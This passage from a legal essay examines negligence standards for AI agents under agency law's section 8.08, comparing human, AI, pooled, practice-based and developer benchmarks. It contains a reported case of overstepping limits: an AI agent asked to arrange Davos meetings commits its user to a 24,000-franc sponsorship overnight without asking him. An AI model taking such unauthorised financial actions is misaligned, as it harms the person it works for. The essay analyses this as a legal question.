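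More recent success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents used by the company's own researchers completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) breaks that average down by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model. The percentages do not include a human success rate on the same tasks, so they cannot show whether, or how far, the agents fall below an ordinary researcher.

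Section 8.08 can accommodate this unevenness because it compares an agent with others in similar circumstances, and the task is one of the circumstances. A broker may be excellent at property insurance but bad at marine insurance. If he mishandles the insurance of a ship, he has breached his duty to the shipowner, and his good work on buildings is no defence. Similarly, a 25% success rate in one kind of work suggests that an AI agent would often breach the standard in that work, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do in others.

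Fault also depends on who knew the agent's limits. A company is easy to fault if it knows its AI agent fails at a task three times out of four and still lets it do that task for clients unchecked. A user who knows the same failure rate and delegates the task anyway has a weaker complaint, more like that of a householder who hires a common labourer to do the plumbing.

Inconsistency on a single task is a harder objection to answer. Suppose the AI agent keeps the flood endorsement in nine renewals out of ten and drops it in the tenth, for no visible reason. The law can still deal with the tenth renewal, because it judges what an agent did on that occasion, and a usually careful broker is still liable when he is careless. But the owner cannot tell in advance which renewal will go wrong, and the GAIA results suggest that the AI agent often can't either. It may therefore fail to stop and ask,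 as a competent broker does when unsure about a policy.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable if nobody does. So a brokerage could meet its duty with a rather unreliable AI agent by having a person compare every new policy with the old one, though it would then save less by using the agent.

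### No professional baseline

Cheong and colleagues also argue, in discussing care, that nobody knows what a competent AI agent looks like. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers who put a price on mistakes have together produced a rough consensus about competent work by brokers and surgeons. AI agents have benchmarks, which developers use to improve and rank models, but a court cannot tell from a benchmark score what is acceptable in a particular job.

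That is a fair criticism of benchmarks, but section 8.08 has never required an agent to belong to a profession. The office assistant who renews the firm's insurance has no licensing exam or professional code, yet the section applies to him. A court would hear evidence of what other assistants do on such errands and reach a view. Where an AI agent takes over a broker's work, brokers' norms already exist, and there are other ways to construct a baseline. Malpractice law grew out of decisions by courts that had few earlier cases to follow. If courts refused to judge AI agents until a settled baseline existed, they would delay one of the main ways of producing one.

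## Whom an AI agent should be compared with

Section 8.08 compares a human agent with "agents in similar circumstances". For a broker or an office assistant, that phrase means a recognisable group of people, but for an AI agent it could mean several things. A court or legislature borrowing the section would first have to choose a comparator, the person, system or group whose conduct sets the standard the AI agent must meet. At least five comparators are possible, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same missing endorsement.

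### A competent human in the role

An owner who has software handle a renewal presumably wants it to do what a competent broker would have done, and a court can find out what that is by asking brokers. Comparing the software with a broker also fits Ayres and Balkin's rule that replacing a person with software should not reduce anyone's duty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that judges who apply an open standard such as reasonable care to a person imagine themselves in that person's position, which they can't do with a program. Regulators could use measured performance in a few fields, such as reading medical scans, but most human activities have no agreed metrics. The paper therefore suggests that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, and that regulators could change the required level as they learn more.

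The UK has enacted a version of this test for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without them. In August 2026, the official text still marked section 2 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The principles were still a draft in September, when the industry body ITS UK supported them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

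The UK government's draft, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to", the lower of the two levels the Act allows. The government's main defence is that a careful and competent driver is already better than average, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. It also worries that a higher standard, which nobody has defined, would delay the vehicles and their benefits. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition, under which a careful and competent driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

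The main weakness of any human comparator is that it may set the standard too low, as some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence thought this one did. The consultation cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless cars in the United States, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A rival could pass by matching a careful human driver's crash rate, even if its cars were far less safe than the technology allows. One remedy is to require a multiple of human performance. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) cites Mark Geistfeld's suggestion that an automated vehicle at least twice as safe as a human driver should attract no liability, although it is hard to say why the multiple should be two.

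The human level can also rise by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that professionals' expectations of their peers shift as a profession adopts a tool. If competent brokers start using software that lists every dropped endorsement, a broker who compares policies by eye may no longer be careful enough. But Ramakrishnan shows in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the comparison can become circular. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate is practically the profession's error rate, so the model can never fall below the professional level, however often it is wrong.

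### Other AI agents

Comparing an AI agent with other AI agents is the most literal way to apply the words "agents in similar circumstances". It also avoids the question of whether software should behave like a person. If one AI insurance agent drops an endorsement that all competing agents keep, its developer will struggle to explain why the agent could not have kept it too. The standard also rises as the products improve, without anyone having to revise a rule.

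However, Diamantis (2025) says in *Reasonable AI* that many contexts have too few algorithms to establish a meaningful baseline for comparison. Ramakrishnan doubts that a larger number would help with general-purpose models, because he sees no principled way to decide which ones belong in the comparison group. A court could include only systems with the same architecture, or only those using as much computing power, and it could compare models alone or together with the tools that another company has built around them. One of his examples, a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down, has no obvious comparison group. Insurance renewal is easier, since a court could at least start with the products that developers offer for that job.

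A more serious problem comes from the word "normally" in section 8.08. Just as it could excuse a careless broker if most brokers are careless, it could excuse an AI agent that loses endorsements if most other AI agents lose them too. This could easily happen, because many products rely on models from the same few companies and may share their faults.

Under negligence law, an entire trade's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Whitney excerpts for students, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers, and the crews' own sets were broken. With a working set, the crews could have heard a forecast of worsening weather in time to shelter, as four other tows did. Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, but the federal appeals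 court still held the tugs liable. It reasoned that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom, and the court could simply have sided with the more careful owners. But its broader statement became the accepted rule, and it applies readily to software. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI safety logs to the tugs' radios, and argues that a developer who has such logs must act on them whatever the rest of the industry does. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) makes the same point about a shop that is slow to clean up a spill. A court may consider how quickly other shops do it, but their practice alone doesn't settle what is reasonable. Anyone who borrows section 8.08 for AI agents should probably replace "normally" with a standard of reasonable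 prudence, which judges already tend to require of human agents.

### The pooled standard

Diamantis would combine the human and AI comparators. Under his pooled standard, an algorithm is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems in the same activity. He claims three advantages: the standard provides a baseline even when few comparable algorithms exist, gives firms a reason to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer, and becomes stricter as algorithms improve and spread.

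Suppose, for example, that humans process 90,000 insurance renewals in a year and make 900 harmful errors, a rate of 1%. AI agents process 10,000 and make 60 harmful errors, a rate of 0.6%. The pooled rate is 960 errors in 100,000 renewals, or 0.96%. Some years later, humans process only 20,000 renewals and AI agents process 80,000, but neither group's error rate has changed. Humans now make 200 harmful errors and AI agents make 480, so the pooled rate has fallen to 0.68%. The table compares one AI agent, which makes harmful errors in 0.8% of its renewals, with each of these rates.

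| Comparator | Rate at first | Agent at 0.8% | Rate later | Agent at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1% | Passes | 1% | Passes |
| Other AI agents | 0.6% | Fails | 0.6% | Fails |
| Pooled | 0.96% | Passes | 0.68% | Fails |

With these error rates, the agent starts to fail the pooled test once AI agents handle more than half of all renewals, even though it works exactly as well as before. Diamantis wants this rising standard, but it doesn't fit his claim about releasing all and only the algorithms that make people safer. If the agent took over the last 20,000 human renewals, it would make about 160 harmful errors where the humans made 200, so it would make people safer and still count as negligent. If AI agents were on average worse than humans, they would push the pooled rate above the human rate, and an agent slightly worse than a human could pass. Whether an agent makes people safer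 depends on whom it replaces, and a pooled average doesn't account for that.

An error rate also does not measure how serious the errors are. A misspelt company name that delays a small claim would count the same as a lost flood endorsement that ruins the firm. Diamantis's wording may allow a remedy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes another passage of his article, in which he compares an AI system with the "weighted average of harm" that all actors cause. A court could apply this comparison by adding up losses instead of counting errors, but a few very large losses might then decide the result.

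The pooled standard fits section 8.08 least well because it depends on an agent's overall record, while section 8.08 concerns what an agent did on a particular occasion. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis says a company would escape liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the system causes fewer accidents than the baseline. If the system causes more, the company is liable for the accidents it causes. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 renewals and the pooled error rate is 0.96%. Its developer would pay for none of the errors if there were 95, but for all of them if there were 97. A human broker gets no such allowance for a good record. The pooled standard therefore seems better suited to deciding whether a product should be on the market than to deciding whether one owner should be compensated.

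The human error rate also doesn't measure human care, because many of the 900 errors would be breaches of duty. If 600 of them were careless, competent brokers would have made only the other 300, a rate of about 0.33%, and the agent at 0.8% would fail the human comparison too. Ramakrishnan allows for this by describing a baseline drawn from doctors who were not negligent. Under the British draft, human driving data should likewise represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. But deciding which of the 900 errors were careless requires applying a standard of care before calculating the rate.

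Small differences in error rates are also hard to establish. An agent that makes 80 errors in 10,000 renewals seems better than a baseline of 96, but the gap could be due to chance. The British government rejected a numerical target for self-driving vehicles partly because early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results. It also found a benchmark hard to set because safety varies so much between types of road. Its draft relies instead on behaviours that examiners can test before a vehicle is authorised, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably.

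### Required practices

Yiheng Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI* also avoids rates. It requires four practices of an AI agent: asking for confirmation before risky actions, showing its sources and how uncertain it is, checking during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keeping tamper-evident logs of what it did.

One of Yao's cases shows why such practices could matter. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that a man had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. It is much easier to say that the agent should have asked him first than to say how often competent assistants or other AI agents make that mistake.

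The best argument for required practices is that they work even where there is nobody suitable to compare the AI agent with. If a legislature made them compulsory, leaving one out might be enough to prove negligence. Lawfare notes that breaches of traffic safety laws can already have this effect. Required logging would also help a court that preferred one of the other comparators, because logs preserve evidence of what the AI agent did. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing.

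The other practices have the same weakness as the confirmation step, because a developer can follow them all and still sell an agent that does poor work. A check on the user's goal might catch a missing flood endorsement if it compared the new policy with the old one, but a crude check might confirm only that the user had a policy. Yao requires checks "proportionate" to foreseeable risks. A court would have to decide what is proportionate, which is close to asking what a reasonable developer would have done.

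### A reasonable developer or deployer

Ramakrishnan would ask directly whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might be dangerous. He thinks whether the model itself "behaved reasonably" is beside the point. Suppose a user asks a model if a mushroom is edible. The model looks it up in a reference database that its developer supplied, finds the wrong answer and passes it on, and the user is poisoned. If the court compares the model with a careful adviser, it has to consider whether the model should have distrusted its developer's database. It might well conclude that the model was right to trust it. Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd that this conclusion could excuse the developer, who may have been careless in supplying the information.

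This comparator also puts the duty on a company that can be sued, so it applies whether or not software can be a legal agent. It works for deployers as well. A court could ask whether a reasonable brokerage would have tested the AI agent on old renewals, limited what the agent could buy or had someone check its work.

For the owner of the small firm, its weakness is that her endorsement may be missing even if everyone was careful. Ramakrishnan would help some claimants by letting a jury hear the case without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. But the limits on suing over purely financial loss are another obstacle. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, and the court denied its claim because it had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan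 would extend the duty of care to financial loss where a model does something much like serious human wrongdoing, such as fraud, but overlooking an endorsement hardly qualifies. An owner who subscribes to the AI agent has a closer relationship with its developer than the lender had with the accountants, but she has also accepted the developer's terms of service.

A court would still need to decide what counts as reasonable in building AI, and Choi distinguishes two standards it could use. Under ordinary care, a jury may find that a whole industry's practice is too lax. Under professional care, which applies to doctors and lawyers, the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession, and even a minority school of thought can count as a custom. Choi argues that professional care may require more or less than a jury would, depending on what the profession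 accepts, so it is not the higher standard.

The difference between ordinary and professional care could be large for AI companies. In her Jotwell review of Choi's article, Rebecca Crootof uses the example of OpenAI, which had published a list of foreseeable harms from its model and its efforts to reduce them. A jury applying ordinary care could find those efforts insufficient, whereas under professional care OpenAI could reply that it did more than most similar companies. Section 8.08 is worded more like professional care, since it also relies on what others normally do, so it could protect developers as long as industry custom is weak.

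Choi would apply professional care only where the work requires a lot of judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable and society cannot do without the service. In 2024 he thought AI did not yet meet the last condition, and he preferred strict liability for the time being. In the longer term, he would apply professional care to the parts of AI development that remain matters of judgement, and ordinary care where experts come to agree on baseline standards. He also notes that professionals cannot disclaim malpractice liability by contract, so a developer that sought professional status for the protection of custom might lose the protection of its terms of service.

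### Evidence of the normal level

Whichever comparator a court chooses, someone has to prove what level of care it sets. For the missing endorsement, the best evidence would probably come from giving competent brokers and the AI agent the same expiring policies, then having someone compare the results without knowing who produced which. Using the same policies matters because firms may give AI agents the easy renewals and leave the complicated ones to people, which would make the 0.6% and 1% in the example misleading. Brokers could then testify about which errors a careful colleague would have caught. Records of insurance claims would be less useful because they would reveal a missing flood endorsement only after a flood.

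A benchmark score alone cannot replace this evidence. It averages results over test tasks that may not include renewing a policy, and it often comes without a human score on the same tasks. Even a good human score would not show which failures were careless. The benchmark score may still help answer narrower questions, such as whether a brokerage had reason to distrust the AI agent before using it.

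Technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, have a similarly limited role. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American cases on technologies from railways to digital platforms. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case in the defendant's favour, and failing to comply was rarely enough to lose it. Courts looked at what a party was using the standard to prove, whether the standard covered the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. The sample was fairly small, but the pattern held across technologies.

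Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be at least as cautious with AI standards, because organisations are writing them before there is much experience of accidents. In the European Union, by contrast, a high-risk AI system that meets an official standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. In an American negligence case, an expert might use a standard to show that a precaution, such as comparing each new policy with the old one, was feasible. The developer's certificate of compliance would not show that the agent made the comparison properly, or that a competent broker would have missed the same endorsement.
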